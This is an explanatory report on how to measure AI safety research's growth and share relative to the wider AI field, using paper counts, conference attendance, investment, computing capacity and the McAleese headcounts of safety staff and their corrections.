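# AI safety's growth measured against the growth of the AI field and AI investment

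## Growth in numbers and growth in share

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Its researchers study why systems behave in ways their developers did not intend, how people could misuse them, and how humans can keep control of systems that act with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction.

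Around 2015 the AI safety field consisted of a few small groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published a list of concrete technical problems that served as an early research agenda. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described a nascent community that had no conference of its own and met at workshops and panels inside the big AI conferences. Governments became heavily involved in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and several have since set up institutes that test AI models. The leading AI companies now employ safety teams. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models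 become more capable.

AI safety also has its own funders. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports the non-profit Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) lists other sources of money, including employees of the AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and individual donors. Chen suspects that the donors' wealth depends heavily on AI. If so, a boom in AI also increases the money available for safety, and some of safety's growth follows almost automatically from AI's growth.

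AI as a whole grew over the same years. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the tenfold rise slightly overstates the growth. Safety papers at those conferences would have had to increase tenfold just to keep the same share of the total.

People who argue about AI policy often cite safety's share of the field. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications were on safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, July 2026) said that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. *Safety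 Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require companies to give a minimum share of their computing power to safety research. Anthropic, which such a rule would bind, has proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI developers disclose how they divide their computing power.

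### What counts as safety

Comparing AI safety with AI as a whole means dividing a measure of safety work (the numerator) by a measure of AI activity (the denominator). Safety work can be measured in people, papers, dollars or computing time. The safety share is safety work divided by all AI work, measured in the same unit and over the same period.

AI safety's share of the AI field depends on which work counts as safety research, and researchers disagree about that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field. They defend a broad definition, under which a project is safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and surveillance as well as work on AI-assisted terrorism or systems that escape control. They also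 document that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. They object to the narrow usage partly because the boundary of a discipline affects which researchers governments consult and which projects get priority. They think it is better to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits than to exclude some by definition.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar view in *AI Safety for Everyone* by reviewing the literature. They searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers traced from 11 influential ones, and screened nearly 2,800 results down to 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train classifiers on wrongly labelled data.

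That result shows how much can depend on the rule. A classifier that copes with bad labels is safer, but it is also a better classifier, so someone with no interest in safety would have good reason to build it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, used a test of purpose instead, asking about research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks" beyond whatever safety comes with better capabilities. Many papers on noisy labels would count as safety research by topic but not by purpose.

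Two definitions cover most of the counts in circulation:

- *Narrow safety* is research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Misalignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Loss of control means that systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.
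- *Broad safety* is narrow safety plus robustness, explainability, security, fairness and related concerns. The exact list varies from one author to the next, so two broad counts may differ simply because their authors drew up different lists.

Which count to use depends on what the reader is worried about. The narrow count leaves out much of the work that matters to someone concerned with all harm from AI. But the broad count can rise while work on alignment stands still, which can mislead someone who fears loss of control. Some evidence suggests that broad growth has been uneven. *AI safety* (2020), an early attempt to count the field's papers, found that interpretability, including explainable AI, contributed more to growth than any other topic.

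The definition of safety work can also change from year to year, and a trend is meaningful only if the same definition is used throughout. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, discussed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Anyone who used each edition's scope to decide what counted as safety work would have recorded a drop, even if no researcher had changed subject.

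*Capabilities research*, the usual counterpart to safety, is work meant mainly to make AI systems more capable. In practice, the term often covers everything not counted as safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) put safety-relevant work at about 2% of papers at the top machine learning conferences and described most of the other 98% as building more powerful systems more quickly. But that 98% includes mathematical theory, medical applications and much else that does little to advance the most capable systems, so a ratio of safety to "capabilities" may be a ratio of safety to everything else. Ratios also differ from shares, since a 2% share is a ratio of 1 to 49 and a one-third share is a ratio of 1 to 2.

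### How a growing field can lose share

Suppose 100 people work on AI safety in a field of 10,000, and some years later 200 people work on it in a field of 30,000. The number of people working on safety has doubled, but their share of the field has fallen from 1% to 0.67% because the field has tripled.

Logarithms give a tidy way to separate the two movements. Write S for safety work and A for all AI work, with 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later. Then:

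ln(share₁ / share₀) = ln(S₁ / S₀) − ln(A₁ / A₀)

The change in the logarithm of safety's share equals the log growth of safety minus the log growth of AI. This always holds exactly, because a share is a quotient and logarithms turn division into subtraction. In the example, safety's log growth is ln 2, or 0.69, and AI's is ln 3, or 1.10. The difference is −0.41, which corresponds to multiplying the share by two thirds, from 1% to 0.67%.

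Subtracting AI's percentage growth from safety's does not give the change in safety's share. Safety grew by 100% and AI by 200%, so subtracting gives −100%, which would mean that safety had vanished. The error is smaller with annual rates. If the change took five years, safety grew by about 15% a year and AI by about 25%, and safety's share shrank by about 8% a year, not the 10% that subtraction gives.

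The left-hand side of the identity is safety's *excess growth*, the growth that remains after removing the growth of the chosen denominator. It is positive when safety grew faster than AI and zero when they grew at the same rate, however fast that was.

Real counts follow the same pattern in milder form. *Brainrot* (2026) reports about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences and similar venues in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. The number of safety papers more than tripled, while their share rose by about a third. In natural logs, the number grew by about 1.20 and the share by 0.29, which leaves 0.92 for the growth of the venues themselves. So roughly three quarters of the growth in safety papers would have happened if safety had only kept pace with the venues. This split is rough because the inputs are rounded. The paper's generative AI figures imply that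 the venues tripled in size over those three years, while its safety figures imply growth of about two and a half times, but safety's share rose in either case.

Whether safety's share of AI has grown also depends on which part of AI it is measured against. According to the paper totals in *Whose Safety?* (2026), NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, grew 2.8-fold between 2020 and 2025, while ICLR, a younger one, grew 5.4-fold. If the number of safety papers had tripled at both, safety's share would have risen at NeurIPS and fallen at ICLR.

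### Yearly flows and accumulated stocks

A flow is an amount per period, such as the papers published in 2025, the grants made in a year or the people hired in a month. A stock is the amount that exists at a given date, such as every paper published so far or everyone employed on 1 January. Flows change stocks, but only some stocks can fall. A headcount can fall because people leave a field, but a cumulative count of papers keeps rising even in a year when output collapses, because papers stay published. A steep cumulative curve is therefore weak evidence that a field is doing well.

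Safety's share of the papers published in a given year can differ greatly from its share of all papers published so far. If a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, with 100 on safety in each of the first five years and 500 in the sixth, safety's yearly share jumps from 1% to 5%. Its share of the accumulated literature is only 1,000 papers out of 60,000, or 1.7%. The 5% is more useful for judging what researchers are turning to now, and the 1.7% for judging how much safety work there is to build on. The gap closes sooner in a fast-growing field because recent years make up more of the total. Of the 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, 21% are from 2024.

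A share is misleading when it divides an accumulated total by a single year's figure, or the reverse. Dividing all safety grants since 2015 by one year's AI investment gives a share that is far too high, while dividing this year's safety hires by the entire AI workforce gives one that is probably too low.

Gan, an economist, builds the distinction between flows and stocks into a model of an AI company. The flow is the computing power that the company divides in each period among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which lowers the danger from later, more capable systems. Two companies could therefore devote the same share of their computing power to safety this year and face quite different risks if one started earlier. In the model, moving computing power out of capabilities research also delays each new capability, which gives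 safety knowledge longer to build up.

### Three questions that people often confuse

AI safety can grow without its share growing, as in the example of 200 safety workers among 30,000. Measuring safety's growth requires only figures for safety, but measuring its share also requires the total it is compared with. Whether the share is large enough depends on how hard the problems are and how much risk people will accept, which counts of papers or people don't measure.

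Public statements conflate growth in numbers, growth in share, and whether current effort is enough. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 70% of respondents thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority than it had. This is an opinion about whether current effort is enough. It does not show that safety is falling behind, because researchers could hold this opinion for years while safety's share rose.

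The word "outpace", which Casper and Mindermann apply to investment in capabilities, is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that spending on capabilities is larger than spending on safety, or that it is growing faster. Only the second implies that safety's share is falling. Suppose safety had grown from 100 people to 400 while the whole AI field grew from 10,000 to 30,000. Safety's share would have risen from 1% to 1.33%, but the gap would have widened, because the number of people working on everything else would have grown from 9,900 to 29,600.

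There is also a case for ignoring the share. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is concerned about the 2%, but it holds that comfort should come from making catastrophic risks negligible, not merely from the proportion of researchers who work on safety. If the central problems have a fixed size, as a missing mathematical proof does, progress depends on how many capable people work on them, and thousands more people building chatbots change little. The share matters more if each new generation of systems brings new ways to fail, or if progress in the rest of AI determines how long safety researchers have. The call by Bengio and colleagues for a third of research budgets to go to safety makes most sense under those conditions, because they describe companies racing towards more general systems and safety problems that more computing power alone will not solve.

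## Choosing a measure of the size of the AI field

Analysts have no agreed measure of the AI field's size and can count papers, researchers, conference attendees, dollars or computer chips. Since 2015, the number of AI publications has roughly doubled, while one common measure of investment has grown more than twentyfold. Whether safety's share appears to have risen or fallen can therefore depend on which measure is used as the denominator.

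Many figures on the size of the AI field come from the AI Index, an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The latest edition is the *AI Index Report 2026*. The institute draws on bibliographic databases, conference organisers and commercial investment trackers, and figures for earlier years change when those suppliers change their data or methods.

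### Publications

Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, which is growth of roughly 9% a year. It gives no number for 2015, but at a steady rate the count would have grown about 2.1-fold between 2015 and 2024. The count covers English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. A program matches each publication's title and abstract to a list of about 15,000 computer science topics. In the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), 2,369 of those topics belonged to AI.

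Some of this growth comes from research in other areas of computer science adopting AI. AI's share of computer science publications rose from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's online summary of the 2025 edition. Presumably many of the additional authors would once have written about databases or networks and now apply machine learning to them. They enlarge the denominator, though few of them work on anything close to the systems that worry safety researchers.

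Other organizations that count AI papers define the field differently and get very different totals. Digital Science, a research technology company, counted 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. A white paper by two Shanghai research institutions and a unit of the publisher Springer Nature counted 273,900 from China alone that year, according to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*. The white paper focused on AI for science, so it probably included many papers in which chemists or biologists use AI as a tool.

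Growth rates also differ. *The state of global AI research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found that AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. That is at least 15% a year, well above the AI Index's long-run rate of 9%. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) says AI publications are growing much faster than those in most other fields, but the table behind the claim covers all of information and computer science, which grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024.

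Publication counts from different editions of the AI Index are not comparable either. Stanford HAI's *2024 AI Index Report* (2024) used a different data supplier and reported roughly 230,000 journal articles and 42,000 conference papers for 2022. Comparing that total of about 272,000 with the 258,000 publications in the 2026 edition would make the AI literature appear to have shrunk.

### Papers at leading conferences

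AI researchers publish much of their most prominent work at a few annual conferences, which have grown far faster than the literature as a whole. NeurIPS published 407 papers in 2015 and 4,036 in 2024, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025). *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reports a similar tenfold rise across five leading conferences.

Researchers have crowded into the leading venues, which grew faster than AI conferences as a whole. Stanford HAI found that conferences' share of AI publications fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, which implies that the total number of AI conference papers increased by only about two thirds. The latest share may be a little low, because the database often records a paper as a preprint before it records the conference.

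Conference counts also depend on the organisers, who can accept a larger fraction of submissions or add new tracks, as NeurIPS did for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. The counts depend on a conference's age too. ICLR published 31 papers in 2015 and 1,094 in 2022, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, and much of that 35-fold rise reflects a new conference establishing itself.

Paper counts are a reasonable measure of the publishing workforce's growth, though not of its size. They would overstate that growth if each researcher were writing more papers, perhaps with help from AI. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of publishing authors accounted for nearly all the growth in papers across arXiv preprints, ICLR submissions and publications in the DBLP computer science database.

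### Conference attendance

Conferences tracked by Stanford HAI drew about 101,000 attendees in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS. The organisers supply the numbers. Stanford HAI's 2025 report put attendance in 2024 at 73,260, up by more than 60,000 since 2014, so attendance grew at least 5.5-fold over the decade. Attendance was already growing fast before the pandemic, by an average of 21% a year from 2011 to 2018 at six of the largest conferences, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*.

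The pandemic disrupted the attendance series. For 2021, when most conferences met online, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) recorded 29,540 attendees at ICML, another large machine learning conference. This was far above the 17,090 at NeurIPS and a third of the total for the 16 conferences surveyed. ICML's organisers had used the number of session visitors as a proxy for attendees. ICML's figure had fallen to 9,100 by 2024 and 8,000 by 2025.

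If 100 safety researchers had attended ICML in both 2021 and 2025, their apparent share of the field would have nearly quadrupled, from 0.34% to 1.25%, without any change in what anyone worked on. At least one ratio quoted in public argument uses ICML attendance, so it depends heavily on which year's figure is used.

Attendance counts for conferences other than ICML also have problems. The robotics conference IROS let people watch its 2020 sessions for up to three months, which inflated its count for that year. The organisers of AAMAS, a conference on software agents, reported users of the online platform in 2020 but registrants in 2021. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that online and hybrid formats make comparisons over time harder.

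The list of conferences also changes. Excluding ACL, ICCV and IUI, attendance rose by about 18% between 2024 and 2025. Comparing the totals in the 2025 and 2026 editions gives a rise of 38%, because only the later total includes those three conferences, one of which (ICCV) meets only every other year.

Even a perfect count of conference attendance would not give the number of researchers, because recruiters, students and curious engineers also attend, many researchers do not, and someone who goes to three conferences is counted three times.

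### The number of AI researchers

The obvious denominator for a count of safety researchers is a count of AI researchers, but estimates of that number differ about tenfold.

One method is to count the distinct names on AI papers. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found 194 authors in 2000 and nearly 54,000 in 2019. The 2019 figure is plausible for a selective set of papers, but the growth since 2000 is implausible. Digital Science found just under 10,000 AI publications in 2000, far more than 194 people could have written, so the dataset's early years must be very incomplete. The average number of authors per paper also rose from about two to about four, so an author count can rise because teams list more people.

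A larger estimate comes from an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the Chinese company Dongbi Data. TMTPOST (2025) reported that they analysed 96,961 AI papers from 2015 to 2024. *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*, by Peng, put the number of researchers in the study at nearly 200,000. This total accumulates over ten years, so it includes doctoral students who published one paper in 2016 and then left the field. It also leaves out people who never wrote a high-impact paper.

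Counting authors at a fixed set of conferences gives a better view of the trend. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (2024) did this for 11 conferences that published 87,137 papers between 2014 and 2023, counting each author once per conference per year. The yearly counts cannot be added across conferences, because a person who published at both NeurIPS and ICML would be counted twice. The choice of conferences also matters. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 top conferences over 25 years but only about a fifth more papers, 106,622.

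All these methods miss people who build AI systems without publishing. The data company Zeki tries to include them by profiling people from their visible output, which can be research, datasets or new models. Stanford HAI used Zeki's data to report 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries listed, which do not include China, is about 523,000. Not all of these people are researchers in the academic sense, since 42% of those in the United States and fewer than 19% of those in India hold a doctorate.

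If 1,000 people worked on AI safety, they would make up 1.9% of the 54,000 authors, 0.5% of the 200,000 researchers or 0.2% of the Zeki total. The Zeki total would be too broad a comparison if all 1,000 were published scientists, and the author count would be too narrow if they included engineers and policy staff. None of these estimates provides a consistent worldwide series from 2015 to the present, so a claim about safety's share of the AI workforce over time has to use conference authors or another group that the analyst can count the same way each year.

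### Private and corporate investment

Private AI investment is venture capital and private equity put into AI companies. Quid, a data firm, compiles the figures for Stanford HAI's AI Index and includes companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The Index's 2026 edition put the total at $344.7 billion in 2025, more than double the $151.5 billion of 2024.

The AI Index chart labels private investment amounts only from 2017, when the total was about $25.7 billion, and estimating the 2015 value from the height of its short bar could introduce error. Total corporate investment, which includes private investment, was $25.4 billion in 2015. Using that figure as an upper limit, private investment has grown at least thirteenfold since then.

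Mixing editions is even riskier for investment figures than for paper counts. Quid keeps adding companies to its database, and Our World in Data notes that this sometimes raises the reported investment for particular years. Stanford HAI's 2022 edition put private investment in 2021 at $93.5 billion. The 2026 edition puts it at $145.4 billion, and gives $113.0 billion for 2022. Combining the old edition's figure for 2021 with the new edition's figure for 2022 produces a rise of 21%, while the new edition alone shows a fall of 22%.

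Private investment figures also leave out much of the spending on AI. Our World in Data (2026), which publishes an alternative series from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that such figures exclude listed companies and companies' internal spending on research or infrastructure, so they miss most of what Google and Microsoft do in AI. They also exclude state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

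Trackers disagree even about the deals they cover. The data firm PitchBook put AI venture capital for 2025 at $244 billion, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a market digest from the bank MUFG. That is $100 billion below Quid's total, partly because Quid also counts private equity. A few deals can also make up much of a year's total. OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than a tenth of Quid's total for 2025, so the denominator would have changed noticeably if that deal had closed some months later.

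Corporate AI investment includes private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. It is the easiest financial series to use because the AI Index gives a total for every year. The total rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $25.4 billion in 2015, $253.0 billion in 2024 and $581.7 billion in 2025. It grew 23-fold from 2015 to 2025.

Corporate investment is also the series least closely connected to AI work. Acquisitions accounted for $214.4 billion of the 2025 total, and that money goes to the acquired companies' previous owners and need not pay for any new research. The total also swings with the market for deals. It fell by 44%, from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201.0 billion in 2023. A safety budget that stayed flat over those two years would have gained almost 80% relative to corporate investment.

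### Capital spending and computing power

Capital spending is the money companies spend on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, and they publish the figures in their accounts. Stanford HAI reproduces a chart showing that annual capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has more than doubled since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Stanford HAI also reports that Google alone spent over $150 billion in 2025. The chart starts in 2018, so it cannot be used to measure growth since 2015.

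These totals cover the whole business, which in Amazon's case includes warehouses. Adding them to private investment would also count some money more than once. For example, an investor gives money to OpenAI, OpenAI pays a cloud company for computing time, and the cloud company uses that income to build a data centre. The same dollar could be counted as private investment, computing costs and capital spending.

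Computing power measures the field's size without using dollars. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At that rate, capacity grows 36-fold in three years. No count of people or papers could plausibly grow that fast, and slower growth would not mean much, since chips keep getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimate appears in the 2025 edition, estimates that the price of a given level of hardware performance falls 30% a year. Capacity therefore grows faster than the money spent on it. It is also a stock, while most safety figures are yearly flows, and much of it is used to serve customers rather than to do research.

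Computing power is more useful as a denominator within a single company. Epoch AI's data divide some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing spending between research and running finished models. The research part is the better denominator for safety research.

### The same safety series against different denominators

Between 2013 and 2024, AI publications grew 2.53-fold and corporate investment in AI grew 17.4-fold. If a measure of safety work had grown tenfold over the same period, it would have risen to about four times its starting level relative to AI publications (10 ÷ 2.53), but fallen to 57% of its starting level relative to corporate investment (10 ÷ 17.4).

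Both calculations are correct, so a writer could accurately report the first to show that safety was booming or the second to show that it was neglected.

Tenfold growth over 11 years is about 23% a year. The table shows how fast safety work would have had to grow to keep pace with each denominator.

| Measure of AI | Years | Growth | Yearly growth needed to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in computer science | 2013–2024 | 2.5-fold | 9% |
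| Attendance at tracked conferences | 2014–2024 | at least 5.5-fold | about 19% or more |
| Papers at five leading conferences | 2014–2024 | 10-fold | 26% |
| Corporate investment | 2015–2025 | 23-fold | 37% |
| Private investment | 2017–2025 | 13-fold | 38% |
| Computing capacity | 2022–2025 | 36-fold | 230% |

The rows cover different periods because the available data do, so small differences between rows mean little. The end year can matter as much as the measure. Corporate investment rose by 130% in 2025 alone, so safety work would have had to more than double that year to keep pace.

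### Matching the denominator to the question

A safety share is valid only if its denominator includes everything in its numerator. NeurIPS's total paper count includes its safety papers, so dividing the number of safety papers by that total gives a true share. Private investment doesn't include charitable grants to safety groups, so dividing grants by investment gives a ratio between two separate flows of money, which can be informative but is not safety's share of AI funding.

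The choice of denominator then depends on the question.

- *How much of the field's talent works on safety?* Divide people by people, and find both groups in the same way. Safety authors at a set of conferences belong over all authors at those conferences. A safety headcount that includes engineers and policy staff needs an AI headcount that includes them too.
- *How much of researchers' attention goes to safety?* Divide papers by papers at the same venues in the same years. If the safety count comes from a search of a whole database, the AI count should come from the same database.
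- *How much of the money for research goes to safety?* Divide research spending by research spending: public safety grants by public AI grants, or a company's safety budget by its research budget.

Data on AI research spending are thin. The AI Index puts AI infrastructure, models, research and governance into a single investment category, which received $143.2 billion in 2025, and doesn't show how much of that went to research. Grant databases offer a closer match, at least for public money. Using Dimensions, Digital Science's research database, an analyst named Draux found that the number of AI grants in the United States rose 12%, from 10,210 in 2012 to 11,467 in 2020. Corporate investment in AI grew fifteenfold between 2013 and 2020. If the number of safety grants had doubled over those years, it would have risen considerably as a share of American AI grants but fallen by more than half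 relative to corporate investment. Grant counts ignore the size of each grant, so dollar amounts would be a better measure where funders publish them.

Investment and computing power are still useful measures for anyone who fears that companies are building powerful systems faster than researchers can learn to control them. These measures track how quickly the resources for building those systems are growing, which a count of papers cannot do. For that purpose, it is best to report AI safety's growth rate next to that of investment or computing power and to call the result a comparison of speeds.

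## Safety researchers as a share of the AI workforce

Analysts usually estimate the share of AI researchers who work on safety from a list of organisations. They estimate the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each one, add them up for each year, and divide the total by an estimate of the AI workforce. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work split among part-time staff.

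Stephen McAleese counted safety staff in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). These are the most detailed public headcounts of the field, and researchers corrected the figures for their own groups in long comment threads on both.

### The 2022 and 2025 headcounts

In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety research and 100 on non-technical work such as governance and policy. The estimate covered only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which is close to the narrow definition of safety. About 80 of the 300 technical researchers worked outside the 20 technical organisations McAleese listed. They were independent researchers, academics and trainees whom McAleese found mainly by looking through recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion.

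By September 2025 the count had reached 620 active technical FTEs at 68 organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45, or 1,109 in total. McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He estimated each headcount by looking at the team page, LinkedIn and the group's published work, then making what he called "an intuitive guess".

A reader soon noticed that Apart Research appeared twice in the technical table, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. McAleese said this was a mistake and merged the rows into a single entry of 30. He also added a few non-technical organisations, so the total hardly changed.

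| | 2022 | September 2025, first version | September 2025, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 620 | 604 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 489 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,109 | 1,104 |

More than half of the technical groups have five FTEs or fewer, while the six largest entries account for about a third of the total. The largest is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs. Groups founded in 2023 or later employ 40% of the technical FTEs.

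### Why growth comes out at 21%, 27% or 40% a year

McAleese reports that the number of technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, but his counts for 2022 and 2025 give a higher rate. Technical FTEs rose from 300 to 620, which is 27% a year, and the total rose from 400 to 1,109, which is 40% a year. The corrected figures give 26% and 40%.

The rates differ partly because they cover different periods. The 21% is the growth rate of an exponential curve fitted to every year from 2010 to 2025, and the field grew slowly until about 2020. The other two rates cover only the three years after 2022, when growth was faster.

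The curve is also too flat because McAleese had only the current headcount for each organisation and used it for every year since the organisation's founding. Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in the 2025 table, so it also has 30 in the data for 2010, the year it was founded. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 would have guessed that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI then, compared with about 50 in the data. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and gave the constant headcounts as the reason.

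The growth rate depends heavily on the starting figure. Counted by founding date, the organisations in the corrected table had 56 technical FTEs in 2015. Growth from 56 to 604 in ten years is 27% a year, compared with 35% from a starting figure of 30.

The 2022 count used a different assumption, that each organisation started with about one person and grew in a straight line to its size at the time. On that assumption, technical staff grew by 28% a year. The older model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the number McAleese then found.

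The data count each organisation at the same full size in every year from its founding, so measured growth comes entirely from new organisations, less any closures. If every existing safety team doubled its staff, the next version of the table would show higher numbers for all past years and no extra growth. When a reader suggested that the curve was levelling off in 2025, McAleese replied that the year was not over and that the data did not yet include organisations still to be founded. But if fewer organisations were being founded, the curve would level off whether or not existing ones were hiring.

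The two lists also differ in what they cover. By founding date, the corrected 2025 table puts 386 technical FTEs in 2022, while the 2022 count had only about 220 at organisations, once the 80 people outside them are set aside. There are two possible reasons for the gap:

- *The 2022 list missed groups that already existed.* It had 20 technical organisations, while the 2025 table has 39 founded by the end of 2022. If this accounts for the whole gap, the number of technical FTEs grew from 386 to 604, or 16% a year.
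- *The groups were smaller in 2022 than they are now.* McAleese counted 10 people at DeepMind in 2022 and 30 in 2025. If this accounts for the whole gap, the number grew from 220 to 604, or 40% a year.

Both happened, so the true growth rate for technical staff at safety organisations is probably between 16% and 40%. The 27% from the simple comparison is near the middle of that range partly by luck, because the 2022 figure includes independent researchers and the 2025 figure includes hardly any.

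The rise in non-technical staff, from 100 to 489, is harder to trust. It amounts to 70% a year, while McAleese's fitted line gives about 30%. Some of the rise comes from new institutions such as the European AI Office, which opened in 2024 to help enforce the EU's AI law and has 50 FTEs in the table. But organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489, nearly three times the 2022 total. The later list is also broader. It includes 79 FTEs at organisations that McAleese classes as advocacy groups, while the earlier count was of people doing research.

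The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, shows how much a looser rule for counting safety researchers can add. McAleese's revised estimate for 2022 was about 4 people at the centre, and the 2025 table lists 25. A member of the centre's staff commented that perhaps a quarter of those 25 worked on questions specific to highly advanced AI, because the centre also covers ethics and the humanities. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated. Using the staff member's figure, the count rose from about 4 to about 6.

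Some of the non-technical growth is real. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. People choose these tags themselves, though, so some of the 300 may have worked on the subject for years before the label became popular.

### People outside safety organisations

The most common criticism of the 2025 count was that it measures the staff of AI safety organisations rather than the number of people who work on AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that many academics do safety research full time without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. The count also includes some staff at safety organisations who do other work, but the researcher expected the omissions to outweigh this. The researcher also thought the center's own entry was too low and would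 have listed 18 technical FTEs instead of 10.

McAleese agreed that he was using the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the field. He gave the example of a language model researcher who splits the week between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods. That person should in principle count as a fraction of an FTE but counts as zero in his table. He said he might add a category for such people.

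The same commenter noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves safety groups. The technical table lists one team at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, or under 2% of the technical total. TMTPOST puts the number of AI researchers in China at about 52,000.

Readers also thought the numbers for the big AI companies were too low. One believed DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese had based these figures on published research agendas and papers, counting teams that work full time on safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that the companies might have many other employees who sometimes work on safety.

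Another commenter estimated the size of the undercount from revisions to earlier figures. The 2022 post estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, while the 2025 post estimated more than 100 for the same year. The commenter reasoned that if each edition adds people the previous one missed, the current edition must be missing people too, and suggested that the 2025 figure was too low by 50 to 100%. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that the switch to constant headcounts explained part of the revision. That part isn't evidence of missing people, so the commenter's range is more likely to overstate the undercount implied by the revision than to understate it.

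A stronger reason to expect an undercount is that safety research has spread beyond the organisations that specialise in it. McAleese already suspected this in 2024, when Vaipan asked on the Effective Altruism Forum about the claim that only 400 people worked on AI safety. McAleese's growth model implied about 580 by then, but he thought the number in academia had grown faster than the number at new organisations.

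Papers also suggest that lists of safety organisations cover a shrinking share of the field. In one collection of papers on the safety of advanced AI, safety organisations or their funders had supported 5 of 9 papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 in 2026. If those proportions roughly hold for people, a list of organisations would have covered about half the field in 2019 and about a sixth in 2026. The 2019 sample is too small for its fraction to mean much, but the 2026 fraction is based on nearly a thousand papers. A list that covers less of the field each year will understate the field's growth as well as its size.

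### Estimates in the thousands

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has made several broader estimates. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, from January 2023, put the number working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe at around 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. McAleese's count from the previous year had the same total and the same split. 80,000 Hours thought another 800 or so people worked in complementary roles, but was highly uncertain about that number.

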